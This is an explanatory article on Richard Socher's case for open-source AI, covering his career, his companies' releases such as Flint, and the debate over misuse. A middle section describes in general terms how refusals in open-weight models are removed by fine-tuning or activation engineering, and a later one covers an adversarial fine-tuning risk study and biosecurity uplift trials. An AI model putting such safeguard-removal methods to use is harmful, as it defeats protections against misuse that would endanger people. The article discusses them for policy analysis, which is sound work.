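# Richard Socher's support for open-source AI models

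## Who is Richard Socher, and what does it mean to release an AI model openly?

Richard Socher (born in Dresden in 1983) is a computer scientist, investor and company founder who has spoken in favour of open-source artificial intelligence. He leads two companies: You.com, which sells web search to AI systems, and Recursive, which aims to build AI that improves itself. "Open-source AI" usually means a model that anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders use it through a website or a programming interface. Supporters of open release say that it spreads the benefits of the technology and lets outsiders study it. Opponents say that it also helps people who want to do harm, and that developers cannot undo a release.

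Socher has dealt with open release as an academic who gave away data and software, a founder who paid to use other companies' models, an investor, and now the head of a laboratory with its own model. His position is known mainly from interviews, a short essay and what his companies release, rather than from a detailed argument for open models.

### Career

Socher began studying natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, in Leipzig in 2003. He moved into computer vision for his master's degree in Saarbrücken and finished a doctorate at Stanford in 2014. Two projects from those years are relevant to openness. In 2009 he was part of Fei-Fei Li's team that built ImageNet, a database of hand-labelled pictures in more than 20,000 categories. Anyone can download the labels and the links to the pictures, but the pictures belong to others.

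Five years later he released GloVe with Jeffrey Pennington and Christopher Manning. It is an open-source program that turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector. GloVe counts how often each pair of words occurs close together in a large body of text, then adjusts the vectors until the product of two words' vectors, plus a correction for each word, comes close to the logarithm of that count. Words that tend to appear near the same words end up with similar vectors. The group also published the finished vectors, so a researcher with no computing budget could download them and build on them, as people now do on a larger scale with downloadable models.

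He then taught at Stanford when, by his account, nobody else was teaching neural networks as the right way to process language. His students included the founders of Hugging Face, whose website now hosts a large share of the world's downloadable models, and he invested in the company's first funding round, as he recalled in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Amazing Answers*. His first startup, MetaMind, offered a general platform for neural networks. Salesforce, the business software company, bought it in 2016 and made him chief scientist.

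At Salesforce in 2018, his team trained a single model on ten different language tasks by phrasing each task as a question about a piece of text. Reviewers rejected the paper. Socher describes the work as the invention of prompt engineering and points out that OpenAI still cited it in its papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3. The work is a fair example of open research, which means publishing methods and results, with or without the model. It also shows a limit of open research, because OpenAI went on to sell GPT-3 and its successors as closed services.

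Socher left Salesforce in 2020 and founded You.com with Bryan McCann. The company started as a search engine for the public and later supplied search to other companies' AI systems. He also founded AIX Ventures, a fund that invests in AI startups. Recursive came into public view in May 2026.

### Commercial interests

Some of these roles give Socher a financial reason to favour open models. Hugging Face is the clearest case, because its business grows as more people publish and download models there. Its chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, has also invested in You.com. AIX Ventures probably gives Socher a similar reason. A startup that can download a capable model for free needs less money to reach a product, which ought to help a fund that invests in startups, though this is an inference from the fund's business. The World Economic Forum's profile *Richard Socher* credits him with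 early investments in nine companies that later reached valuations of $1 billion or more, and TBPN Digest's *Richard Socher on You.com, enterprise AI search* (2025) put the fund's assets at $500 million.

You.com has a mixed interest in open models. In early 2024 it offered subscribers OpenAI's closed GPT-4 for $10 a month, and it relied on GPT-4 to coordinate other models and often to write code. Today it sells search to AI systems of every kind, so it gains when models are plentiful and cheap, whoever makes them. It has also guarded its own methods. When the podcast's host asked how You.com's research features worked, Socher said he would try to be interesting without telling the competition exactly how his company did it.

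Recursive gives Socher his strongest reason to keep his work closed. Alphabet's GV fund and the investment firm Greycroft led a $650 million round that valued it at $4.65 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026). In July 2026 Amazon (2026) announced a $410 million agreement under which Recursive will run its automated research system on Amazon's cloud. Investors at that price are paying for a lead over other laboratories, and Recursive would give that lead away if it published the system behind it. It gives up far less by releasing a small coding model, as it did with Flint in October 2026. Its shareholders also include the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, which sell hardware both to people who run open models and to closed laboratories.

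So he has financial interests on both sides. Those interests don't fully explain his attitude, since ImageNet and GloVe came out before Hugging Face, You.com or Recursive existed. But they are still a good reason to check his factual claims against evidence from people who have no stake in them.

### From a closed service to open source

A language model is essentially a very large formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the model processes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then adjusts every weight slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. It does this to minimise the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Socher gives the example of a sentence about somebody leaving New York City and driving north. To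 predict the next word well, the model must give Boston or Montreal a higher probability than Miami, so it learns some geography. After training, the weights hold nearly everything the model has learned, so anyone with the weights file, the code to run it and a powerful enough computer has the model.

With a closed service, the developer keeps that file. Users send and receive text, and can do only what the interface permits. Some developers let customers tune a private version, but it stays on the developer's machines. The developer can read or refuse requests, change the price, withdraw the model, and decide who gets access. When OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models in 2026, it at first offered them only to organisations that the US government had approved, with safeguards against dangerous biological, chemical and cybersecurity requests. Some of those organisations could use versions with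 the safeguards relaxed, as the DeepLearning.AI newsletter reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*.

Open weights mean that developers can download a model and customise it, as Ghaffary (2026) explains in writing about Inkling, the first model from the startup Thinking Machines Lab. A user can run such a model without an internet connection, keep private data on a private machine, compress the model to fit smaller hardware, train it further on new examples, and share copies if the licence allows. Flint is an open-weight model. According to *Introducing Flint*, Recursive offers its weights on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits free use and modification. But weights alone do not show what text the model was trained on or how the developer prepared that text, so a user can modify the model without being able to rebuild it.

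Open source in the strict sense closes that gap by adding the code and enough information about the data to study the model and change how it is trained. Nvidia went a long way in this direction with Nemotron 3 Super, for which it published training datasets and recipes as well as weights, according to another issue of the same newsletter, *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*. With the data, outsiders can search for private information or check whether the training text included the answers to a benchmark test. They can also change one part of the recipe and train the model again to see what difference it makes, though few can afford the computing for a large model.

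Socher, like much of the press, says "open source" without separating these cases, and the difference matters for judging his position. A startup building a product on somebody else's model needs the weights and a permissive licence, but can usually do without the training data. A scientist studying why a model behaves badly may need the training data most. Researchers can publish a finding about a dangerous behaviour without releasing any model.

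### Why a release is hard to control

A downloaded model is a file that people can copy without limit. If the developer discovers that the model is more dangerous than it believed, it can take down the download page and publish a safer version, but it can't delete the copies other people have or make them switch. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer has to enforce it in court, after the fact, against people who have been identified. The developer of a closed model can change it for every user in an afternoon.

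A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights has to allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet, because later users may get more out of the weights than the developer could. A developer can also start with restricted access and open up later, but it cannot take back weights it has already released. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) compares the risks and benefits of open release with other ways of pursuing the same objectives, which is of practical importance because the decision to release cannot be reversed.

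Permanence would matter less if the safeguards stayed in place, but users can remove them. The developer of a closed service typically trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and monitors accounts for signs of abuse. The filters and account monitoring run on the developer's machines, so they are not part of the download. The download does include the trained refusals, which are part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can change them.

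The usual method is fine-tuning, which means briefly training the model further on new examples. If the examples show the model answering requests that it used to refuse, it learns to answer them. In activation engineering, the user alters the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it runs, to suppress the pattern that accompanies a refusal. A growing body of research has found that the safeguards on open-weight models are brittle against both methods. People also trick closed models into giving forbidden answers with carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, but the developer has a chance to notice the trick, patch the weakness and shut the account.

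Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it new knowledge, so a model that knows little about viruses will still know little about them. The danger comes from what a model can do but its safeguards prevent, and this grows as models become more capable. Fine-tuning also has legitimate uses, such as adapting a model to a software firm's own code, and developers have not yet found a reliable way to allow such uses while preventing people from removing safeguards.

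Much of the argument about open release is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. If an attacker could do the same damage as easily with a search engine or a jailbroken closed model, the marginal risk is small, even if the damage would be severe.

### The record, by date

- Early 2024: the interview with The Cognitive Revolution. Socher mentions that a new version of Apple's phone software, iOS 17.4, is due in March, which fixes the time of recording. This is the most direct evidence of his views, because he talks in his own words about open source, open research and misuse, and also puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity close to zero. He was speaking off the cuff, at a time when GPT-4 was the model to beat.
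- July 2025: an interview that TBPN Digest summarises, including a remark that open-source models have made university laboratories relevant again. The wording is the summariser's, so it is weaker evidence than a transcript.
- Undated, but probably before March 2026: Socher's *AI Safety Paradox*, a short essay on his own website. It argues that cheap superintelligence will favour defenders over attackers, and it says briefly that open source makes this outcome more likely. It is a written argument with stated assumptions, which makes it easier to test than an interview.
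- 27 March 2026: an interview with the website Thought Economics, which You.com dates in *What Does It Actually Take to Build AI That Works?* (2026). Socher repeats the argument about defence and explains what Recursive is for, but does not discuss releasing models. It is good evidence for his view of safety and only indirect evidence for his view of openness.
- 22 September 2026: his book, *The Eureka Machine* (2026), whose subject is how AI will speed up scientific discovery. It gives his considered view of what the technology is good for. A general enthusiasm for AI in science is compatible with either open or closed models.
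- 21 October 2026: the release of Flint, which Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, reported two days later. This is evidence of conduct. It establishes that a company Socher runs will give away the weights of a small coding model, and leaves open what he would do with a model at the frontier, that is, among the most capable in the world.

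## Why does Socher think open models help startups and competition?

Socher argued briefly in the early 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution that open source helped companies of You.com's size compete with Google. He said Google had held a near-monopoly on search for almost two decades and made $500 million a day. He thought a company earning that much doesn't want its market disrupted, and that this was why the inventors of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, had all left Google. Outsiders could now use their invention, and open source helped them turn it into a product. A startup could now build a service that would have cost "billions of dollars" five or ten years earlier, and users would get better answers.

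This argument is about the cost of entering a market. Socher granted that the remaining work was still complex, since a search product has to answer millions of questions, stay online, avoid made-up facts and include the day's news. He also conflated the savings from open models with those from scientific progress. He said that five or ten years earlier the "research wasn't there yet", so some of the saving came from that progress and would have existed without downloadable models.

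The dates also suggest that he meant more than open weights. You.com had apps that wrote code and essays inside its search results in early 2022. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) begins its timeline of important open-weight models with Meta's LLaMA, released a year later in February 2023. So the "open source" that helped You.com at the start was probably published research and free software at least as much as open weights.

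### What You.com built and what it rented

You.com needed an index of the web, which no open model could supply. It had to build its own because Google's was hard to get access to and Microsoft's Bing was expensive. Google and Bing return a short snippet for each page, which suits a person scanning ten links. You.com's index returns long passages from many pages, which a language model can read before it answers. To test the index, Socher's team used open datasets of questions that came with a paragraph containing the answer. They removed the paragraphs and measured how often each search engine could find the answer on the web. Socher says You.com beat both Google and Bing.

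The company also needed about ten smaller systems around the language model. Socher's example was a user who asks when Barack Obama was born and then types "where was he born?" A simple program sends only those words to the search engine, and they don't identify "he." You.com first rewrites the question using the whole conversation. Another of its systems determines whether a search is needed, since a love poem about the Bay Area doesn't need citations. To illustrate how the simple version fails, Socher pointed to free projects that already connected a language model to a search engine.

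In the same interview, Socher agreed that You.com paid to use OpenAI's closed GPT-4 for the hardest reasoning. His example therefore supports only the narrower claim that a small company could enter the market because it did not have to train a leading model itself. Paying for OpenAI's service avoided that expense just as downloading a free model would have.

Downloading a model gives a startup security of supply, which renting one can't. Socher had experienced the lack of it when Microsoft, for a long time the only large seller of search results to other companies, raised its prices by a factor of five to twenty. He said he could not have served consumers at the new rates. He didn't extend the point to language models, but it applies to them, since OpenAI controlled both the price of GPT-4 and access to it. A good free model also limits what closed developers can charge, even to customers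 who never download it.

### Why Google kept its users

Cheaper technology did not win You.com the consumer market. Its early users asked for a product more like Google, with bluer and more prominent links. Socher told Thought Economics that they scrolled past the AI summaries at the top of the page because they mistook them for advertisements. Public expectations changed only when ChatGPT, a closed product, appeared. You.com then dropped the traditional search page. Socher said the company "never quite had the funding" to build its own frontier models.

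Control over phones mattered too. iPhone users could not make You.com the default search engine in Apple's Safari, so the company built its own browser. In early 2024, Socher was looking forward to a new screen that would offer iPhone owners in the European Union a choice of browsers, including You.com's, an opportunity that open weights could not have given him.

One company's history can't settle whether open models help startups compete, and You.com may have failed with consumers because of its design or marketing, as Socher himself partly suggests. But it does show that open models reduce the cost of the model, while a challenger still has to pay for a search index, find customers and get past the default search engines on other companies' devices.

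Socher worries about the price of other inputs for the same reason. According to TBPN Digest, he objected in July 2025 to websites charging AI companies to read their pages, arguing that only Google could afford to pay at scale. You.com's business depends on reading the web, so he has a direct stake in this. His objection also doesn't address how publishers would pay for the writing, and developers of open models have a similar problem funding their work.

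### How far behind are open models now?

In Socher's 2024 interview, the host said that basically nothing matched GPT-4 for general reasoning. A startup that wanted the best reasoning had to pay OpenAI for access. Open models have since come much closer to the best closed ones.

Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, recorded at the start of December, explains how people usually measure the gap between open and closed models. They take an open model's score on a broad index of benchmarks, find the leading closed model it has just overtaken, and count the time since that closed model came out. On the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, Amazon's new open-weight model Ergo scores about 38, and China's much larger Kimi K3.1 Pro scores in the low forties. Lambert counts the gap in months and calls Ergo the best American open-weight model in some time.

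Socher's argument is stronger now than when he made it. A company building a reasoning mode like You.com's today could run it on a model it controls, if it accepted somewhat lower quality than the best closed models offer. The lower quality matters little for many products, but it matters more to a startup whose selling point is having the best answers.

Running such a model still costs money. Ergo has about a trillion parameters (weights), far too many for an ordinary computer, so a startup must rent or buy data-centre hardware. The licence may cost money as well. Amazon released Ergo with an acceptable-use policy and a revenue-sharing licence, which entitles the developer to part of what some users earn from the model. Such licences are becoming more common. They weaken the case that open models help startups enter the market, because a successful startup will owe money to a company that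 may also be its competitor.

### Who pays for the training?

Developers adopt these licences because training is expensive and free downloads bring in no money. To recover what it spent on training, a developer must sell enough answers at a price above the cost of producing them. If anyone may copy the weights and sell answers from them, rival hosts will push the price down towards that cost, and the developer will never earn back its training costs. Closed developers suffer too, since they have to compete with the free model. Investors who foresee this will put less money into training. In July 2026, Dean Ball, a writer on technology policy and former White House adviser, objected that free weights discourage investment.

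If Ball is right, the success of the startups Socher wants to help would help cut off the supply of open models they depend on. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known opponent of that view. He has long argued that basic AI models will become shared infrastructure, like the free software that runs most of the internet, and that companies will contribute to them because they make their money on what they build on top.

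Other people made both arguments, so neither should be attributed to Socher. 20VC's 2023 interview with him, *Does Value Accrue to Incumbents or Startups in the AI Race*, included a question about whether he favoured LeCun's open approach, but the show notes do not record an answer.

Recent events partly support LeCun. Lambert points out that Nvidia and Amazon both want capable models to be cheap and plentiful because each has its own chips to sell or rent. Amazon's chief executive also told investors that customers want a good open model they can control, and worry about depending on China. Such companies can treat *F* as a marketing cost. Investors also still fund closed development, and backed Recursive in 2026, when strong free models were already available.

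This reply's weakness is that it leaves startups dependent on the strategy of a few very large companies. A chipmaker will give models away as long as that sells chips. Lambert calls it a crucial question whether revenue sharing works for the laboratories that have tried it, because that may determine whether they keep releasing open models.

### University laboratories

Socher has made a similar claim about science. Asked on TBPN's 9 July 2025 broadcast whether the next breakthrough would come from a large AI company or a university, he replied that open-source models had made universities relevant again, according to TBPN Digest. Researchers could work with models close to the frontier without a tech giant's computing budget. He thought that the era of progress through more data and bigger models was maturing, and that the next advances would need new ideas. His segment starts 2 hours and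 43 minutes into the recording, which is a better source for quotations than the digest.

The digest's list of key points instead describes the claim as wider access to "frontier-class compute". That can't be right as worded, because downloading a model gives a laboratory the result of someone else's computing but no computers. With the weights, a university group can examine the model's internal workings, train it further or look for its failures. If the developer kept the training data private, the group can't find out how that data produced a behaviour.

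Scientists need open source in the strict sense for that kind of work. Lambert's lecture lists several such models, including OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), also calls for strict open source, for the sake of science and society.

Others doubt that access to models is enough to restore universities' influence. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, quotes the optimisation researcher Ben Recht's complaint that "small innovations on small models have no relevance or impact". Universities are also losing researchers. Meta reportedly offered top researchers packages of $100 million or more, which Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* treats as a sign of market failure. Socher named Christopher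 Manning, one of his doctoral advisers at Stanford, as typical of the academics who would matter more in future, but Manning had just become a partner in Socher's investment fund.

Socher has good grounds for saying that open weights let universities do research they otherwise couldn't. But he offered little evidence for his forecast that the next breakthrough will come from universities.

### Flint

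Socher's companies have also released their own work. The main example is Flint, a coding model that Recursive built from scratch in under four months and released on 21 October 2026. Version 1.1 followed in December.

Flint has 40 billion parameters but uses only 2.5 billion of them for each token. It does this with a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary "dense" model passes every token through all of its weights. Flint has 256 small blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that scores how well each of them suits the token at hand. The six experts with the highest scores process the token, and one shared expert always does, as 杨 (2026), in *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布*, reported for the Chinese technology site DoNews. In the standard form of the design, the output for a token *x* is

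*S*(*x*) + *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + … + *g*₆*E*₆(*x*),

where *S* is the shared expert, the *E*s are the six chosen experts and the *g*s are weights that come from the router's scores.

The design suits laptops because a computer has to read the active weights from memory for every token it produces, and reading 2.5 billion numbers takes far less time than reading 40 billion. All 40 billion must still fit in memory, and at the usual 16 bits each they would take up about 80 gigabytes. Recursive stored most of them in about 4 bits each. According to Constantin, Socher said this shrank the model by 71%, which would leave roughly 23 gigabytes. To limit the loss of accuracy, Recursive trained the compressed model to imitate the 16-bit version, and it scores within 0.7 points of the original across the company's benchmarks.

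Flint produces about 131 tokens a second on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Pro chip and 48 gigabytes of memory, and about 156 on Nvidia's RTX Spark, which is up to twice as fast as similar models. It scored 89.7% on SWE-bench Pro v2, a test of software engineering tasks, and leads all mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion parameters on three tests of coding by AI agents. It also rivals dense models of 25 to 40 billion parameters at more than five times their speed. Recursive warns that Flint may need more guidance than the larger closed models, and advises users to break complex jobs into smaller ones.

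The Eureka Machine, Recursive's automated research system, worked on nearly every part of Flint. It proposes ideas, writes the code to try them, runs the experiments and uses the results to decide what to try next. For Flint's architecture, it started from a design with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, tried different numbers and sizes of experts, and chose the version that seemed likely to offer the best mix of speed and coding ability. It also wrote the low-level code that runs the model on Apple and Nvidia chips. According to Nvidia, that code made Flint 55% faster on the RTX Spark.

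Recursive recommends Flint for the practical advantages of a downloaded model, such as privacy, offline use and no charge per request. It also describes the project as a test of the Eureka Machine. Recursive doesn't argue in its announcement that open models help competition, science or safety, so Flint isn't a statement of Socher's general case for them. But the release does help startups in the way he described in 2024, because the Apache licence lets a company build a commercial product on Flint without sharing its revenue.

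| Part of the project | What Recursive offered in its October announcement |
|---|---|
| Flint's weights | Free download under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| "rec", a program for running Flint on recent MacBooks | Released on the code-sharing site GitHub |
| Methods of design, compression and speed-up | Summary in the announcement |
| Training data | Not offered |
| Training code | Not offered |
| The Eureka Machine | Described in blog posts, not offered |

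You.com has followed a similar policy. Socher told Thought Economics that it publishes comparisons that let customers check its accuracy, but he has withheld the details of how its products work. At both companies, he has given away what attracts users or proves quality and kept the technology behind the products private. This is ordinary commercial behaviour and is compatible with a sincere belief in open source.

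Flint's release is weak evidence of whether Socher would release the weights of a frontier model. Publishing the Eureka Machine, or a model that matched the best closed ones, would be much better evidence because it would be a real sacrifice. Flint's release is also weak evidence of how he weighs danger against benefit, since much larger open models, such as Kimi K3, were already free to download when it came out.

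## How does Socher answer the argument that open models can be misused?

Socher accepts that people will use AI to do harm. In the early 2024 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he agreed with Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now works on AI safety, that the three threats to consider are intentional misuse, accidental misuse and loss of control. "Obviously, intentional misuse is real," he said. He thought loss of control so unlikely that a couple of researchers working on it would be enough, and he expected most of the harm to come from "people using more and more powerful tools against other people".

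Open release most directly affects the risk of intentional misuse, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Socher gives three replies to this worry in different parts of the interview. They are about past false alarms, the difficulty of laboratory work and what the law should target.

### GPT-2 and CTRL

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on a given subject. The company published a small version and held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use it for spam and fake news. It then released bigger versions one at a time, ending with the full model in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the intervals gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

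Researchers disagreed at the time about whether OpenAI should release its full language model. In The Gradient's *OpenAI*, a critic granted that the company was right to worry about misuse but still called for full release. In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, another writer defended the decision to withhold it. That writer thought comparisons with Photoshop missed how easy fake media had become to produce and how heavily people now relied on social media for the truth. Socher made the Photoshop comparison himself in 2024. He said people should have distrusted photographs ever since Photoshop worked well, and would soon have to distrust video and voices too.

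In September 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, Socher's own team released a language model with 1.63 billion parameters. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) called it the largest language model yet made public. Socher was the last of the paper's five authors.

Besides the preceding words, CTRL takes account of a label *c*, called a control code, so that the probability of a text *x* is

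*p*(*x* | *c*) = *p*(*x*₁ | *c*) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁, *c*) × *p*(*x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂, *c*) × …

During training, each text began with a label showing where it came from, such as a book, a product review or a particular web forum. A user could choose a label to get text in that style. Given the opening words "A knife", CTRL wrote a scream under the horror label and a satisfied customer's four-star rating under the reviews label. A tool that writes customer reviews on demand is close to what OpenAI was worried about.

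The team knew that CTRL could be misused, and its paper has a section on ethics. Keskar and colleagues treated openness and replicability as central to science, and doubted that scientists' self-imposed moratoriums had worked in the past. Before the release, they imagined how people might abuse the model and asked experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, to review their plans. They published a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force, and asked users to email them about how they were using the model.

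This is the closest Socher has come to publishing a reasoned release policy, and he wrote it with four co-authors. It is more careful than his 2024 remarks. But once the weights were public, the team relied on users' goodwill, and spammers were unlikely to contact the team.

### One false alarm

By 2024 Socher regarded the GPT-2 episode as hype. He said that much more powerful models had come out and "I haven't seen the apocalypse happen". He also had not seen language models cause a huge change in disinformation on the web.

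He has a fair point about the people who made the prediction, but GPT-2 is poor evidence about much stronger models. Suppose one person believes open models will always be safe, and another believes they become dangerous once they can hack as well as an expert. Both would expect GPT-2 to be harmless, so by Bayes' rule its harmlessness hardly changes the odds between their views.

The stronger models that followed are better evidence because each tested a higher level of ability. But GPT-4, the strongest of them in early 2024, had the protections of a closed service, so its record can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had published the weights.

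A harder test came in April 2026, when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a closed model with exceptional hacking ability, and warned that the fallout could be severe if such abilities spread. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked. By Lambert's reckoning, the Chinese company Z.ai had already released an open-weight model of similar ability, GLM-5.3, and more than a month had passed with little public sign of change.

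"Black October" then brought a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. At the end of the month, Lambert still largely stood by the argument, but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. The damage so far had fallen on companies that run large digital products and faced an expensive effort to fix them. This is a better argument for Socher's side than GPT-2 was, because it concerns a model that people had good reason to fear. But it rests on a few weeks of observation, and criminals may need longer to turn a new tool into a working business.

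### Could an open protein model help someone make a virus?

Socher's second reply concerns AI models that design proteins. Proteins carry out most functions in living things, so such a model could lead to new medicines. He granted that people could also use proteins to "build very bad viruses", but he did not think an open protein model would be "the main deciding factor" in whether someone succeeded. He said that anyone with a laboratory able to make and test new viruses could use directed evolution instead.

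Directed evolution is a way to improve a protein without understanding why a change helps. Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing it with enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. A researcher starts with a protein that already does the desired job a little, makes many random variants, measures how well each one works, and repeats the process with the best of them. This requires a laboratory that can make and measure large numbers of variants.

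Socher's Salesforce team had worked on the alternative with ProGen, a model published in 2020. ProGen treats a protein as a sentence whose words are amino acids, and it learns to predict the next amino acid. Users can label the kind of protein they want, much as they can label the style they want in CTRL. In the interview, Socher praised a Salesforce protein paper that several companies were building on. He presumably meant the ProGen paper, although he didn't name it and dated it to 2018.

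The trouble with his reply is that a design model saves laboratory work. If a fraction *p* of candidate proteins do what an engineer wants, the engineer must test 1/*p* of them on average to find one. A model that raises *p* from one in a thousand to one in fifty cuts that average from 1,000 tests to 50. So if the laboratory is the bottleneck, the model could matter a good deal, at least to a group with limited equipment and time. Socher's argument works best for large, well-funded laboratories, which need the model's help least.

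Design models have also moved beyond single proteins. McPhillips (2026), in *AI creates 16 new viruses from scratch, showing promise and drawing warnings*, reported in August that scientists had used AI to create genomes unlike any known in nature for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The blogger eukaryote, who has an academic background in bacteriophages, thinks the novelty is exaggerated (*Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, 2026). Eukaryote compares the model to one that studied many copies of a famous poem and then loosely paraphrased it. The researchers also had to make and test the designs, as Socher would expect. Even so, eukaryote would like such work to stop.

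### Trials with novices and experts

General chatbots raise a separate problem because they might teach people the laboratory skills that Socher assumes they lack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this, which ran from June to August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the ordinary internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

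Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on most of the intermediate steps, and a pooled estimate across all the tasks was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty ranged from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

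This supports Socher, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill, better models may not help them much. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so part of the barrier was the quality of the AI, which is improving quickly.

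AI already helps novices a lot with biology on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, covers a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks. That study had 57 participants, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials since 2023. Several earlier trials found no significant benefit, but they were small. One laboratory trial had eight participants and another had ten.

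According to the review, AI gives specialists speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting more than new basic competence. People with some university biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Socher considered someone with a fully capable laboratory, who doesn't need the model, and by implication someone without one, who can't use it. His argument leaves out the partly trained person with modest equipment, who might both need the model and be able to use it.

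Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational skills, so inexperience is weak protection. This is expert judgement, based on about 60 years of collective laboratory experience at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and the poor completion rate in the 2025 trial suggests that even foundational skills take novices a long time to learn. The evidence favours Socher on complete beginners using the models of mid-2025, but it is much less reassuring about trained people using current models. None of these trials compared capable laboratories with and without a protein model, which is the case he described.

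### Should the law target acts or models?

Socher's third reply is that governments can ban the dangerous act. He called proteins "a great example for where regulation makes sense" and pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. He said the United States had outlawed such work a couple of months earlier. That was an overstatement, since federal rules at the time mainly set conditions on research funding and Congress had passed no general ban.

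He contrasted this with the European Union, which he accused of trying to outlaw or over-regulate models "above a certain number of parameters" because of science-fiction scenarios. The EU's AI Act does not ban large models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission may also consider other factors, including the number of parameters, when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk.

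A common estimate of training computation is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations on 10 trillion tokens, which is under the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ on 20 trillion, which is over it. So Socher described the rule wrongly, but his complaint still holds because computation is a crude measure of danger. A small model trained on viral genomes could be more worrying than a large one that writes marketing copy.

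His own example poses a problem for his argument, though. As he said, the scientists who do gain-of-function research usually want to prevent disease. A government that bans their work acts before anybody has been hurt, because an accident or a theft could be catastrophic. The same reasoning can support restricting the release of dangerous weights, if the release itself is treated as the dangerous act. A law against making a virus also does little to deter someone who is already willing to commit mass murder, and no court can recall the weights once they have been released.

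Socher's views on regulation are easy to overstate. AIX Ventures' *Bloomberg Technology* is headlined "Impossible to Regulate AI, You.com CEO Says", and in its one-sentence summary he calls the attempt "pointless", but both paraphrase him. AIX Ventures' *Content Hub* dates the item to 5 April 2023, less than a year before he endorsed a ban on some biological research and said that Europe's habit of legislating to prevent harm "makes sense". Either he softened his position or the headline simplified it. The transcript of the 2024 interview also misattributes to him a passage about "radical uncertainty" and being "pretty libertarian", which was spoken by the host, Nathan Labenz, before he asked Socher for his view.

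### How much danger does one more release add?

All three replies depend on marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do. OpenAI tried to measure it before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. They trained the model until it rarely refused harmful requests, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

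Even then, gpt-oss did worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology it was about as good as the best existing open models or slightly better, but it was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added "minimal marginal risk". They had not given the other open models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstated the danger of gpt-oss relative to them. However, OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release.

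Developers now compare new models with much stronger ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial by the developer, Reflection, that tested whether its Beam model helps novices plan a biological attack more than the open-weight Kimi K3 does. The participants did no laboratory work, and the trial was too small for statistically significant results. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

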